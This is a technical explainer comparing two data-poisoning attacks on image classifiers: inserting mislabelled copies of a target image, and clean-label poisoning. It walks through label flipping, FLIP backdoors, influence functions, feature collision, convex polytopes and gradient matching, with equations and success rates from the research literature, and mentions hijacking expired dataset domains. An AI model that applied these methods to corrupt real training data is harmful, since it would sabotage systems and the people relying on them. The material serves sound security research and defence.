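# Comparing data poisoning with mislabelled copies and clean-label data poisoning

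## The two attacks and the terms for comparing them

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker changes some of this data, and the attack takes effect when someone trains a model on it.

Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to classify one particular photograph of a car as a ship, and does not mind if the classifier still recognises every other car. The photograph is the *probe*, and "ship", the wrong answer the attacker wants, is the *target label*.

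One way to attempt this is to add copies of the photograph to the training data, each labelled "ship". These *mislabelled copies* teach the model the wrong answer directly. The other way leaves the photograph out of the training data. The attacker picks existing training images, perhaps a hundred of them, and alters each one slightly. The labels are unchanged and still correct, so ships are labelled "ship" and trucks are labelled "truck". The attacker calculates the alterations so that a model trained on them will be more likely to classify the probe as "ship". This calculation is usually done on a *proxy model*, one that the attacker can inspect and that resembles the model under attack. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) compares the two attacks on cases such as car and ship, using the mislabelled copies as a "topline", a comparison that shows roughly how large an effect could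 be.

### Training, loss and the perturbation bound

A classifier learns from *training examples*. Each example pairs an input x, here an image, with a *label* y, here a word such as "ship". Many poisoning experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including cars and ships. Researchers train the model on most of the images and hold back the rest as test images, which stand in for the inputs the model will receive in use. The probe normally comes from the test images.

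The classifier assigns a probability to each class for an image. The *loss* measures how badly those probabilities fit the label. A common loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the labelled class. If the label is "ship" and the model gives "ship" a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05; if the model gives it 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

The model's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, a long list of adjustable numbers that researchers write together as θ. The *gradient* of the loss has one entry per parameter, and each entry tells how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write one step as

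θ_new = θ_old − (α / |B|) · Σ ∇θ L(f(x, θ_old), y)

where B is a small batch of training examples, the sum runs over the pairs (x, y) in that batch, f(x, θ) is the model's output, L is the loss, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over many batches. The input and the label both enter the formula, so a change to either one changes the step.

*Retraining* means running the procedure again on changed data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes training from scratch, which starts from random parameters, from fine-tuning, which starts from an already trained model. In the fine-tuning it describes, only a final classifying layer learns from the new data, and the features it uses stay fixed. The attacker's problem has the same form in both cases. Sosnin and colleagues write D for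 the clean data set and M for the whole training procedure, so M(D) is the trained model. The victim controls M, while the attacker chooses a changed data set D̃ from those they can produce, looking for the one whose trained model M(D̃) best serves the attack.

Two quantities limit the attacker. The *poisoning budget* is the number of training examples that the attacker may insert or change, given as a count or as a share of the data. The *perturbation bound*, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make to any one input. The size of a change is measured with a norm, which for images is usually the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8, about 3% of the range, which is hard to see. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found bounds of 8/255, 16/255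 and 25.5/255 in earlier work on CIFAR-10. The largest of these lets every value shift by a tenth of the range, which is noticeable.

### Three goals

Cinà and colleagues divide poisoning by the attacker's goal. In *indiscriminate* poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model worse overall. The taxonomy of attacks by the US standards agency NIST (2025) includes one of the first cases, from 2008. The attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words from ordinary emails, and a filter that trained on it began to reject legitimate mail.

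*Targeted* poisoning aims at particular test inputs and leaves other predictions alone. The car photograph is a case of this.

In *backdoor* poisoning, the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger and later adds the trigger to any input they choose. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a small yellow sticker on it. A backdoor attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the input at test time. The attacker with the car photograph needs access only to the training data and leaves the probe unaltered.

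The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the model gives the attacker's chosen output, but what counts as a trial depends on the attacker's goal. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate for a backdoor as the probability that a test image carrying the trigger gets the target label, so a single poisoned model yields a percentage. When the attack targets a single probe, each poisoned model yields only a hit or a miss, and researchers must repeat the whole attack to get a rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged over 100 trials, drawing a new probe and new images to alter for each one. A 90% success rate for a backdoor is therefore not directly comparable to a 90% success rate for a targeted attack.

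### What the attacker can change

An attacker's knowledge is a separate matter from what the attacker can change. Both attacks on the car photograph require the attacker to have the photograph in advance. Cinà and colleagues remark that earlier papers had often left this requirement unstated, although an attack designed for one test image cannot be expected to work on another, even in the same class. Beyond that, inserting mislabelled copies requires very little knowledge of the model, while calculating alterations requires the model itself or a good proxy.

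An attacker may be able to change inputs, labels or both. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) gives inputs and labels separate columns in its summary of known attacks, and NIST lists a "label limit", which prevents the attacker from changing labels. In the bounded setting defined by Sosnin and colleagues, the attacker may modify up to n examples, moving each input by at most ε and each label by at most ν. If ε is zero, the attacker can change only labels, and if ν is zero, only inputs. In their unbounded setting, the attacker can replace up to n examples with arbitrary data.

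An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing labels alone. In the experiments in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), the attacker does this by changing 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels, or 3%. Such an attacker still cannot put the car photograph into the training data, as the last column of the table shows.

| The attacker controls | What this permits | Example | Does it yield a mislabelled copy of the probe? |
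|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | New labels on up to n existing examples; no input changes | Relabelling 1,500 CIFAR-10 images | Only if the probe is already in the training data |
| Inputs only, within ε | Small alterations to up to n existing inputs; no label changes | Adding a faint calculated pattern to pictures of ships | Only if an image with the label "ship" already lies within ε of the probe |
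| Inputs and labels, within ε | Small alterations and new labels on the same examples | Altering another car picture slightly and relabelling it "ship" | Only if some training image already lies within ε of the probe |
| New inputs, which someone else labels | Any input at all, with whatever label the labeller gives it | Posting images online for a dataset builder to collect | Only if the labeller makes a mistake |
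| Whole new examples | Any input with any label | Adding the car photograph with the label "ship" | Yes |

An attacker who can replace whole examples can do everything that the other rows permit. They can put back the same image with a new label, or a slightly altered image with its old one, and Sosnin and colleagues accordingly treat both as special cases of replacement. It follows that, for the same number of examples, the best attack by replacement is at least as strong as the best attack from any other row. (This holds for replacing examples. Someone who can only add new ones leaves all the originals in place, and the guarantee lapses.)

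### Flipping a label and inserting a mislabelled copy

*Label flipping* means changing the labels of examples that are already in the training set. Inserting a mislabelled copy requires more, because the attacker must control both an input and its label. The two are easy to confuse, partly because both are often called label flipping. NIST, for instance, calls label flipping an effective targeted attack, but then describes insertion, in which the adversary "simply inserts several poisoned samples with the target label". The broader term *label manipulation* covers both.

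The difference is large for the car photograph. An attacker who can only flip labels has to use images already in the data. They could relabel the cars that most resemble the probe and hope that the error spreads to it, but this might also make the model misclassify other cars. They can create a true mislabelled copy only if the probe is already a training example, which careful experimenters rule out. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) deleted every test image that also appeared in their training data, because poisoning an image in both sets would have been trivial.

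An experiment that compares mislabelled copies with clean-label poisoning varies more than the correctness of the labels. The attacker who uses mislabelled copies controls both inputs and labels and may choose any input, while the clean-label attacker controls only the inputs and may change them only slightly. If mislabelled copies work better, the reason may be the wrong label or the freedom to put the probe itself into the training data.

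### Where "clean-label" came from and what it means

Research on corrupted training data is older than research on neural-network poisoning. Goldblum and colleagues trace one line of it to theoretical work from 1985 and 1993 on learning from data with random errors. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) used label noise as an attack. They flipped labels, some at random and some by design, in the training data of support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate classes with the widest possible margin. A year later, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, the same three injected specially made training data to raise the classifier's test error. The assumptions in this line of work favoured the attacker. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022), which extends it, assumes that the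 attacker has perfect knowledge of the system and its data and that every label is equally hard to flip, to find the worst damage that label noise could do.

Shafahi and colleagues thought it was too much to assume that an attacker controls the labels. In many settings, human reviewers label each example by how it looks, and malware detectors often take their labels from third-party antivirus programs, so an outsider can supply an input but can't choose its label. They also thought that control of labels made the targeted problem too easy, because it allows a "straightforward one-shot attack" in which the attacker adds the probe with a flipped label and the model overfits to it. Their attacker therefore controls only the inputs. The attacker makes an image that looks ordinary to a person but resembles the probe in the network's internal features, leaves it on the web, and waits for a data-collecting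 program to pick it up. They called this a *clean-label* attack because the poisoned examples "appear to be labeled correctly according to an expert observer".

*A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) expresses the clean-label condition as y_s = y_h, meaning that the label stored with an input must equal the label a human would give it. The human judges the altered input, so an attack can fail this condition even if it changes no labels. Schwarzschild and colleagues found such failures among attacks that their inventors had presented as clean-label. In one example, the method of Shafahi and colleagues had turned a picture of a cat into something unrecognisable. In its original form, that method penalised large changes but set no hard limit on them. Goldblum and colleagues listed "true clean-label attacks" among the field's open problems for much the same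 reason.

The 2022 survey notes that people can still recognise an image under a great deal of noise, so an example can look tampered with and still have a correct label. *MetaPoison* (2020) is stricter and requires poisoned images to appear both unmodified and correctly labelled. It is better to judge the label's correctness separately from the visibility of the changes, which the perturbation bound covers.

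Some work uses the term more loosely than the human standard. *SAGE* (2026) describes clean-label attacks as those that alter the features and leave the original labels intact. Abbasi and colleagues use both senses. In their notation, a clean label is one that equals the original, while in their taxonomy it is one that remains plausible. The two senses nearly always agree when alterations are small, but they differ when the attacker can change an input without limit.

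Suppose the training data contains a picture of a ship labelled "ship", and the attacker can overwrite the image but not the label. They replace the picture with the car photograph. The attack is clean in the loose sense because the label is unchanged, but the training data now contains a mislabelled copy of the probe, exactly as if the attacker had inserted one.

Some very large datasets are open to this kind of swap because they store web addresses with captions and leave users to download the images. Whoever controls an address can serve a new image under the old caption, so comparing captions before and after would not reveal the swap. *SAGE* cites earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset such as LAION-400M or COYO-700M by buying expired domains that the dataset pointed to. In a dataset of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images.

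## How mislabelled copies change a prediction

The effect is easiest to see in a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training examples and has no parameters to train. To classify a new input, it finds the k stored examples closest to that input and returns their most common label.

With k = 5 and no poisoning, the five nearest neighbours of the car photograph are probably other cars. The attacker then adds three copies of the photograph labelled "ship". These fill three of the five places, because they lie at distance zero from the probe and nothing can be closer. The vote is at least 3 to 2 for "ship", whatever the other two neighbours are. In general, (k + 1)/2 copies decide the vote. For k of 3 or more, this holds even if the training data also contains the photograph once with its correct label.

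The copies can affect the prediction for another input only if they are among that input's k nearest neighbours. The classifier may therefore also label a very similar photograph "ship", but its prediction for a car with five neighbours closer than the copies does not change.

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) uses a related construction for membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular labelled image was in the training data. For k = 5, the attacker adds two copies of the image with the correct label, two with a wrong label, and one slightly different image with the same wrong label. If the original was in the data, it supplies the third correct vote at distance zero, and the classifier predicts the correct label. If it was absent, the slightly different image takes the fifth place and the prediction is wrong. The prediction therefore always reveals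 membership. An attacker who only wants a wrong prediction would leave out the correctly labelled copies.

### Training a network on the wrong answer

An attacker who targets a neural network wants the trained model to have a low loss L(f(x_p, θ), y_t), where x_p is the probe and y_t is the target label. Each mislabelled copy adds exactly this term to the total loss that the victim's training reduces. The victim therefore does the attacker's optimisation, and the attacker needs no proxy model. Whenever a batch contains a copy, that copy's contribution to the update moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the attacker's loss fastest.

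Correctly labelled cars in the same batch may push the prediction back toward "car". Repetition helps the attacker, because 16 copies enter the updates 1,600 times if training makes 100 passes over the data (100 *epochs*). The network can also fit both the mislabelled copies and the correctly labelled cars if it learns a feature that separates the probe from other cars, such as a detail of the background.

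The balance is easy to calculate when the training data contains the same image with two different labels. Suppose there are r copies with the target label and one with the correct label. If p_t and p_c are the probabilities that the model gives to those two labels, the combined cross-entropy loss is

−r · log p_t − log p_c

and it is lowest when p_t = r/(r + 1) and p_c = 1/(r + 1). With 16 copies, that gives about 94% for the target label and 6% for the correct one. If the correct example is absent, the lowest loss comes from giving the target label the whole probability.

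### The *Truth Serum* experiment

Tramèr and colleagues tested mislabelled copies on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They picked 250 random images from the original training set, chose a random wrong label for each, and inserted 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 copies of each image with that label. They trained 128 models for 100 epochs with *augmentation*, in which the training program randomly flips and crops the images. Each model trained on a random half of the original images, so about half the models had seen any given image with its correct label. The results from the models that had not seen it apply better to the car photograph, which is a test image.

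All 250 attacks ran at once to save computing time, so the training set contained up to 4,000 mislabelled examples alongside 25,000 original ones. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 88%. Repeating the experiment with only 50 images gave similar results, so the strength of each attack does not seem to have depended on the others.

For one of the plotted images, "ship" is the correct label, not the attacker's. The table gives the range of probabilities the models assigned to "ship".

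| | Models that had seen the correct example | Models that had not |
|---|---|---|
| No mislabelled copies | 99.99% to 100% | 99.98% to 100% |
| 16 mislabelled copies | 0.4% to 28.5% | 0% to 2.4% |

If a model gives "ship" at most 2.4%, the other nine classes share at least 97.6%. At least one of them must get more than 10%, so the model misclassifies the image. Most of the probability presumably went to the label on the copies, since all 16 had the same one. The 6% calculated above also falls within the range for models that had seen the correct example.

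This is a single image, chosen for illustration. The other four in the same plot moved in the same direction, and with 16 copies all five ended up on roughly the same scale of confidence, although they had started on different scales. Tramèr and colleagues scored their attack by how well it exposed membership, not by how often the model gave the wrong label. They measured the share of members that the attacker identified while wrongly naming only 0.1% of non-members as members. Eight copies raised this share from 7% to 59% on CIFAR-10, and poisoning raised it from 22% to 69% on CIFAR-100. The gain was largest for images whose membership had been hardest to detect. Among the 5% of CIFAR-10 images that were safest without poisoning, four copies raised the share from 0.1% to 43%.

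They also varied the poison in three ways.

The first variation was in the choice of wrong label. With four copies per image, the choice mattered little as long as all four copies had the same label. A random wrong class worked slightly better than the most or least likely wrong class. Using four different wrong labels worked much worse, and at low false-positive rates it made the attack weaker than with no poisoning. Consistency should matter for misclassification too, because four copies with four different labels would not train the model to favour the target label. The ranking of the wrong classes may not carry over. If the aim is simply to cause an error, the class the model rates second most likely should be the easiest to reach, but in this test it worked slightly less well than a random class.

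The next experiments used eight altered copies per image. Some copies had added noise, and others were rotated and shifted. In a third version, each colour value was changed by up to 8/255 to make existing models as confident as possible in the *correct* label, and the copies were then given the wrong one. Every version did worse than exact copies. Again, this result is about membership. An attacker who cannot predict exactly which picture the model will receive might prefer rotated and shifted copies, since they attach the wrong label to a wider range of inputs.

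In the final experiment, the attacker had only an image similar to the real one. Each CIFAR-10 image was paired with its nearest neighbour according to CLIP, a model that converts images into numerical features, and many of the pairs showed the same object from another angle or at another scale. The attacker inserted four mislabelled copies of the similar image, then queried the model on it to guess whether the real image had been in the training data. The detection rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. Because the attacker poisoned and queried the same picture, the experiment did not test whether a wrong label spreads from one view of an object to another.

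Exposing membership and causing an error are different goals, as a test by Tramèr and colleagues shows. When they capped the loss that any single example could contribute, the copies still drove confidence in the correct label very low, but members and non-members became hard to tell apart. The attack was therefore much weaker by their measure, though it would have served an attacker who wanted a misclassification almost as well. They also set no limit on how conspicuous the poison could be and left clean-label versions to future work, so their ranking covers only variants of the mislabelled copy.

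### Memorisation and other views of the same object

Once the attacker has inserted copies of the probe, the probe is a training example, so testing the model on it measures how well the model has fitted its training data. A large enough network can fit wrong labels as well as right ones. Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, trained networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10 after making 20% of the labels wrong. The smallest networks learned mostly the correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones, while the large networks learned all of the wrong ones as well. Changing the prediction is harder with a clean-label attack, because the model never trains on the probe and the effect has to carry over from other images.

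A network that memorises a wrong label can also give that label to slightly altered versions of the image. Gamba and colleagues removed increasing amounts of fine detail from the training images and found that large networks still gave the labels they had learned, even for altered versions of wrongly labelled images. In a more usual set-up with augmentation, the agreement weakened for the strongest alterations. These networks trained for 4,000 epochs, forty times as long as those in *Truth Serum*, and even the altered images stayed very close to the originals. The results make it likely that a mislabelled copy also changes the answer for a lightly compressed or slightly blurred version of the car photograph, but they give no reason to expect the same for a photograph of the car from behind.

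Researchers have tested whether clean-label attacks work on views of the target other than the one used to design the poison. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, call it "overly ideal" to design and test the poison with the same picture. They used pictures of 20 cars, each photographed about 100 times through a full turn. Poison designed from one view with an existing method rarely worked on views outside the range that included the known one. Artificially augmenting the known pictures did not help, which suggests that flips and crops are a poor substitute for real changes of viewpoint.

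More photographs of the target helped. In *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), designing the poison from five views of a car instead of one raised success on unseen angles by 12 to 16 percentage points, while still using only five poisoned images. Chen and colleagues gave the attacker ten views and allowed changes to 1% of CIFAR-10's training images. Their best method for a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, succeeded on 90% of the remaining views, compared with about 1% without poisoning.

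The corresponding test for mislabelled copies would be to insert copies of one car photograph, labelled "ship", into the training data and then try the model on four groups of images: the photograph itself, lightly edited versions of it, other photographs of the same car, and other cars. If the model labels only the first two groups as ships, the attack works against a system that will receive that file, such as an upload filter, but not against a camera that will photograph the car in the street. If the model also labels the other photographs of the car as ships, the attack works on the car itself. If it labels other cars as ships too, the attack is no longer selective, and the victim is more likely to notice.

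### Changing labels without inserting the probe

An attacker who can only flip labels can still plant a backdoor. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) presents a method for this called FLIP. In the paper's main example, the model learns to classify a truck as a deer when the picture contains a trigger, such as a faint wave pattern across the whole image.

FLIP has three steps. The attacker first trains "expert" models on data with an ordinary backdoor, in which truck pictures carry both the trigger and the label "deer", and records the parameters along the way. The attacker then searches for new labels for the clean images. Starting from recorded parameters θ_k, one training step on a poisoned batch leads to θ_{k+1}. A step on the same batch, with the triggers removed and the new labels in place, leads to φ_{k+1}. The search adjusts the labels to reduce

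‖θ_{k+1} − φ_{k+1}‖² / ‖θ_{k+1} − θ_k‖²

so that training on clean pictures with the new labels moves the model nearly as the poisoned pictures would. At this stage a label can be a mixture of classes. In the last step, the attacker picks the images for which a wrong class most exceeds the correct one and flips those labels outright.

After training on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels flipped (2% of the total), the network classified 99.4% of trucks with the wave pattern as deer. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. Relabelling random trucks as deer took roughly ten times as many flips to produce a working backdoor. The success rate depended heavily on the trigger and network, as these results from Jha and colleagues show.

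| Trigger | Network | 300 flips | 1,000 flips | 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave pattern | ResNet-32 | 54.9% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Patches in the four corners | ResNet-32 | 95.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Three altered pixels | ResNet-32 | 6.0% | 21.2% | 29.9% |
| Wave pattern | ResNet-18 | 32.2% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| Wave pattern | VGG | 9.2% | 48.0% | 69.5% |

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* repeats the wave-pattern attack with 1,500 flips and reports a success rate of 99.7% for trucks to deer, and between 94% and 99% for three other pairs of classes. Of the 1,500 flips, 1,297 were on pictures of trucks and 1,209 changed the label to "deer", although the method requires neither. A corner patch worked in only 32.4% of cases, but that test used one corner where the original used four, so it does not count as a failed replication.

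FLIP and the mislabelled copy solve different problems. FLIP works on pictures of trucks that the attacker has never seen, so memorising a particular test picture cannot explain its success. But it needs the trigger, so it would not make the model misclassify the unaltered car photograph.

Later work has reduced the number of labels the attacker has to flip. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, look for a trigger that occurs naturally in some of the images, such as a background colour, instead of fixing a trigger and looking for labels that will teach it to the model. The attacker can't freely choose the trigger, but relabels the images that show it most strongly, and at test time a generative network adds the feature to a new picture. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time after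 relabelling 0.5% of the images outside the target class, or about 225 pictures, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

Xu and colleagues also found that FLIP depends heavily on the attacker knowing the victim's type of network. Jha and colleagues had found a weaker dependence. Labels they designed on a ResNet-32 reached 98% on a ResNet-18, better than labels designed on the ResNet-18 itself, but only 40% on a large pretrained vision transformer. The two teams used different networks and numbers of flipped labels, and Xu and colleagues attacked all classes at once, while Jha and colleagues mostly attacked one. FLIP evidently transfers between some networks, but an attacker could not rely on this.

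Other attackers have more access than FLIP's attacker, who acts once, before training starts. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), the attacker chooses in each round of training which labels to flip within a controlled part of the current batch.

Flipping labels without a trigger is even simpler, but it tends to affect a whole class. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), flipping 48 labels, 0.5% of the training set, made a classifier mistake trucks for cars 95.7% of the time. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so misclassifying every truck could have lowered accuracy by no more than about three points. Cars make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so an attacker who made a model classify most cars as ships in order to get one photograph misclassified could lower its accuracy by up to ten points.

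## How altered inputs with unchanged labels change a prediction

The clean-label attacker has to change the prediction for the car photograph by altering other pictures. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write this task as two nested optimisations. The attacker chooses alterations δ_1 to δ_n that

minimise L(f(x_p, θ*), y_t), with no colour value changing by more than ε.

The victim's training supplies the parameters θ*, which minimise

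(1/N) Σ L(f(x_i + δ_i, θ), y_i)

over all N training examples. For examples the attacker cannot touch, δ_i is zero.

The alterations appear only in the victim's training problem, so they affect the attacker's loss only through the trained parameters θ*. To improve an alteration by gradient descent, the attacker would have to trace the effect of each colour value through every update of the training run. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov could solve the problem directly for support vector machines, but the calculation is infeasible for deep networks. Attackers therefore replace the victim's training with something simpler. *MetaPoison* differentiates through two steps of training and averages over 24 networks at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues estimate that this takes as much computation as about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training.

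### What the proxy model is for

All the methods below need numbers from a trained network, such as its internal features for an image or the gradient of its loss. The victim's final model does not exist when the attacker makes the poison, so the attacker calculates these numbers on a proxy model. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that a poisoner has to predict a model that will adjust to the poison, whereas someone who alters an input at test time faces a fixed model.

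How closely the proxy matches the victim's network depends on what the attacker knows. If the victim takes a public pretrained network and trains only a new final layer, the attacker can download the same network and compute exactly the same features. In a *grey-box* setting, the attacker knows the type of network but not its parameters, and trains their own network of that type. In a *black-box* setting, the attacker knows neither, and usually designs the poison using several types of network at once. Zheng and Li, in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, consider the grey-box assumption mild, because only a limited number of network types reach high accuracy and a guess may be close enough.

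### Estimating the effect of one altered image

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates the effect of altering a training example using influence functions. An influence function describes how the trained parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more. The rate of movement is −H⁻¹∇θL(x_i, y_i), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. H measures how strongly the training data constrain the parameters, so multiplying by H⁻¹ gives larger movements in directions that the data barely constrain.

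Altering an image takes the weight 1/N away from the original and gives it to the altered version. The parameters then move by about

−(1/N) H⁻¹ [∇θL(x_i + δ, y_i) − ∇θL(x_i, y_i)].

For a small δ, the bracket is roughly ∇x∇θL(x_i, y_i) δ, which is how the training image's gradient responds to a change in its colour values. Multiplying by the probe's own gradient gives the estimated change in the probe's loss:

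−(1/N) ∇θL(x_p, y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇x∇θL(x_i, y_i) δ.

This is linear in δ, so it gives the direction to push each colour value. Koh and Liang set y to the probe's correct label and raised the loss, whereas an attacker with a target label would set y to that label and lower the loss. With only two classes, both choices lead to the same wrong answer.

Koh and Liang tested this on a classifier that separates dogs from fish. They took a pretrained Inception network and trained only its top layer on 1,800 images. The model correctly classified 591 of 600 test images, and they attacked each of the 591 separately. They slightly changed the colour values of a training image, retrained the model, and repeated this 100 times.

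| Training images altered | Share of the 591 predictions flipped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% (335 images) |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | All but one image |

Altering a single training image also flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test photographs, which showed the first author's dog in various poses and settings. The training image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model had been less certain of it than of any other training image. Uncertain examples have a high loss, so they affect the model's parameters strongly.

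The alterations had to be small enough that each picture still rounded to the same 8-bit colour values as the original. Saving an altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit image file would have erased the change, so the experiment is better evidence of how sensitive the model was than of what an outsider could do by posting pictures online.

The estimate assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss with the parameters at its minimum. This suits a single final layer but not a deep network. Koh and Liang added a correction for other cases and tested it on a small network with 2,616 parameters. The corrected estimates of the effect of removing a training example had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual effects. Zheng and Li consider that the method needs too much computation for large networks and datasets, even with the shortcuts Koh and Liang used to avoid inverting H. Koh and Liang expected the attack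 to become harder as the training set grew. *Infusion* also relies on influence functions.

### Feature collision

A typical image classifier converts each picture into a list of numbers, its *features* φ(x), and its last layer separates the classes by drawing flat boundaries between these lists. Shafahi and colleagues exploited this structure. Their attacker starts from a base image b that already has the target label, here a picture of a ship, and looks for the image x that minimises

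‖φ(x) − φ(x_p)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Minimising the left-hand term moves the features of the ship picture toward those of the car photograph. The right-hand term keeps the picture looking like the original ship, and β sets the balance between them. An unpoisoned model would classify the altered picture as a car. But the picture is still labelled "ship", so a model trained on it has to move the boundary to put it on the ship side. The car photograph has almost the same features, so it usually ends up on that side too.

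Shafahi and colleagues used the same dog-and-fish task as Koh and Liang and added one poisoned image for each probe. All 1,099 attempts succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class. On average, the decision boundary turned by 23 degrees, but overall test accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The attack worked just as well when no colour value could change by more than 2/255. The attacker needed the network and its parameters, but not the rest of the training data.

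Shafahi and colleagues explain that the task favoured the attacker. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it was certain to fit the poisoned one.

Shafahi and colleagues tried to make a small CIFAR-10 network classify an aeroplane as a frog by adding one frog picture, altered to have the aeroplane's features, to its training data. The attack failed when they retrained every layer. Retraining changed the early layers, removing the flaw that the poison relied on, and hardly moved the final boundary. The altered frog's features became similar to those of other frogs again, while the aeroplane's features stayed similar to those of other aeroplanes.

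To prevent this separation, they mixed a faint image of the probe into each base image, 30% probe and 70% base, before optimising it. With 50 such images, they got a bird classified as a dog in about 60% of trials. For aeroplanes and frogs, the rate was 53% for random probes and 70% for the aeroplanes the clean model was least sure of. Mixing in the probe makes the method more like adding a mislabelled copy, because the training data now contains 50 faint versions of the probe with the target label. It also far exceeds the usual perturbation bounds, since 30% opacity can change a colour value by as much as 76 out of 255.

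### Surrounding the probe

Feature collision depends on how closely the proxy network's features match those of the victim's model. Two networks trained on the same pictures compute different features, so an altered ship that sits next to the car photograph in the proxy may lie far from it in the victim's model. Zhu and colleagues looked for a condition that would be easier to meet in an unknown network. They placed several altered images around the probe instead of placing each one on top of it.

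They proved that two statements are equivalent:

- Every linear classifier that gives all k altered images the target label also gives it to the probe.
- The probe's features are a weighted average of the altered images' features, φ(x_p) = Σ c_j φ(x_j), with weights c_j that are not negative and add up to 1.

A linear classifier assigns a class to a region bounded by flat surfaces. Such a region is convex, so if it contains all the altered images, it also contains every weighted average of them. These averages form a *convex polytope*, the solid with the altered images at its corners. The attacker searches for alterations and weights that bring the probe inside this solid, or close to it, in several proxy models at once.

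The guarantee applies to the victim's features, which the attacker can only approximate. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the attack works with such approximations. They altered five pictures of ships to make the model classify one picture of a frog as a ship, and repeated this for 50 frogs. The five ships made up 1% of the 500 images on which the victim trained a new final layer. With 18 proxies of six types, the polytope attack succeeded in about half the trials or more against most networks, while feature collision succeeded in less than half against every network. The polytope attack could still work when the proxies and the victim's pretrained network shared no training images.

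When all layers were retrained, the attack's success rate fell to almost zero, even against a network type among the proxies. The theorem covers only the final linear layer, and retraining had changed the features that layer receives. Zhu and colleagues then built the polytope in several layers of the proxies at once. This raised the success rate above 60% against every network type among the proxies, but GoogLeNet, which was not among them and has a rather different design, remained very difficult to attack.

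The search also stops too early, as soon as the probe enters the polytope. This leaves the probe near a face, where a small difference between proxy and victim can put it outside. *Bullseye Polytope* fixes all the weights at 1/k, which puts the probe at the centre. Compared with the method of Zhu and colleagues, this raised the success rate by 7.44% on average when only the final layer was trained and by 26.75% when all layers were. It also removes the slow search for weights, which cut the time to make ten poisoned images from 603 minutes to seven.

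### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues designed their attack for victims who train the whole network from random parameters. They start from the mislabelled copy, which an attacker without constraints would simply insert. The clean-label attacker cannot, but training uses an example only through its gradient, so the attacker can look for correctly labelled images whose gradient resembles the one that the mislabelled probe would have had:

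∇θL(f(x_p, θ), y_t) ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇θL(f(x_i + δ_i, θ), y_i).

The sizes of gradients vary greatly during training, so the attack matches only their direction. If g_p is the gradient of the mislabelled probe and g_s is the sum of the poisoned images' gradients, the attacker minimises

1 − (g_p · g_s) / (‖g_p‖ ‖g_s‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the expression is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The attacker picks n training images that already have the target label and gives each a random alteration within ε. The attacker then adjusts these alterations over 250 steps to reduce the expression, using a single trained proxy model. The attacker does this from eight random starts and keeps the best result.

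Alignment matters because a small training step along one gradient also lowers any other loss whose gradient is less than 90 degrees away. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the training gradient stays within that angle of g_p, the gradient of the attacker's loss, and the steps are small enough, the attacker's loss falls at every step. The gradient of a mislabelled copy is g_p itself, so its cosine with g_p is exactly 1 whatever the parameters are. The clean-label poison aligns the gradients at the proxy's parameters, and this alignment has to carry over to all the parameters the victim's model passes through during training. In a test on a ResNet-18, it carried over well enough to keep the average alignment slightly positive throughout poisoned training, while in clean training the average turned negative after the early epochs.

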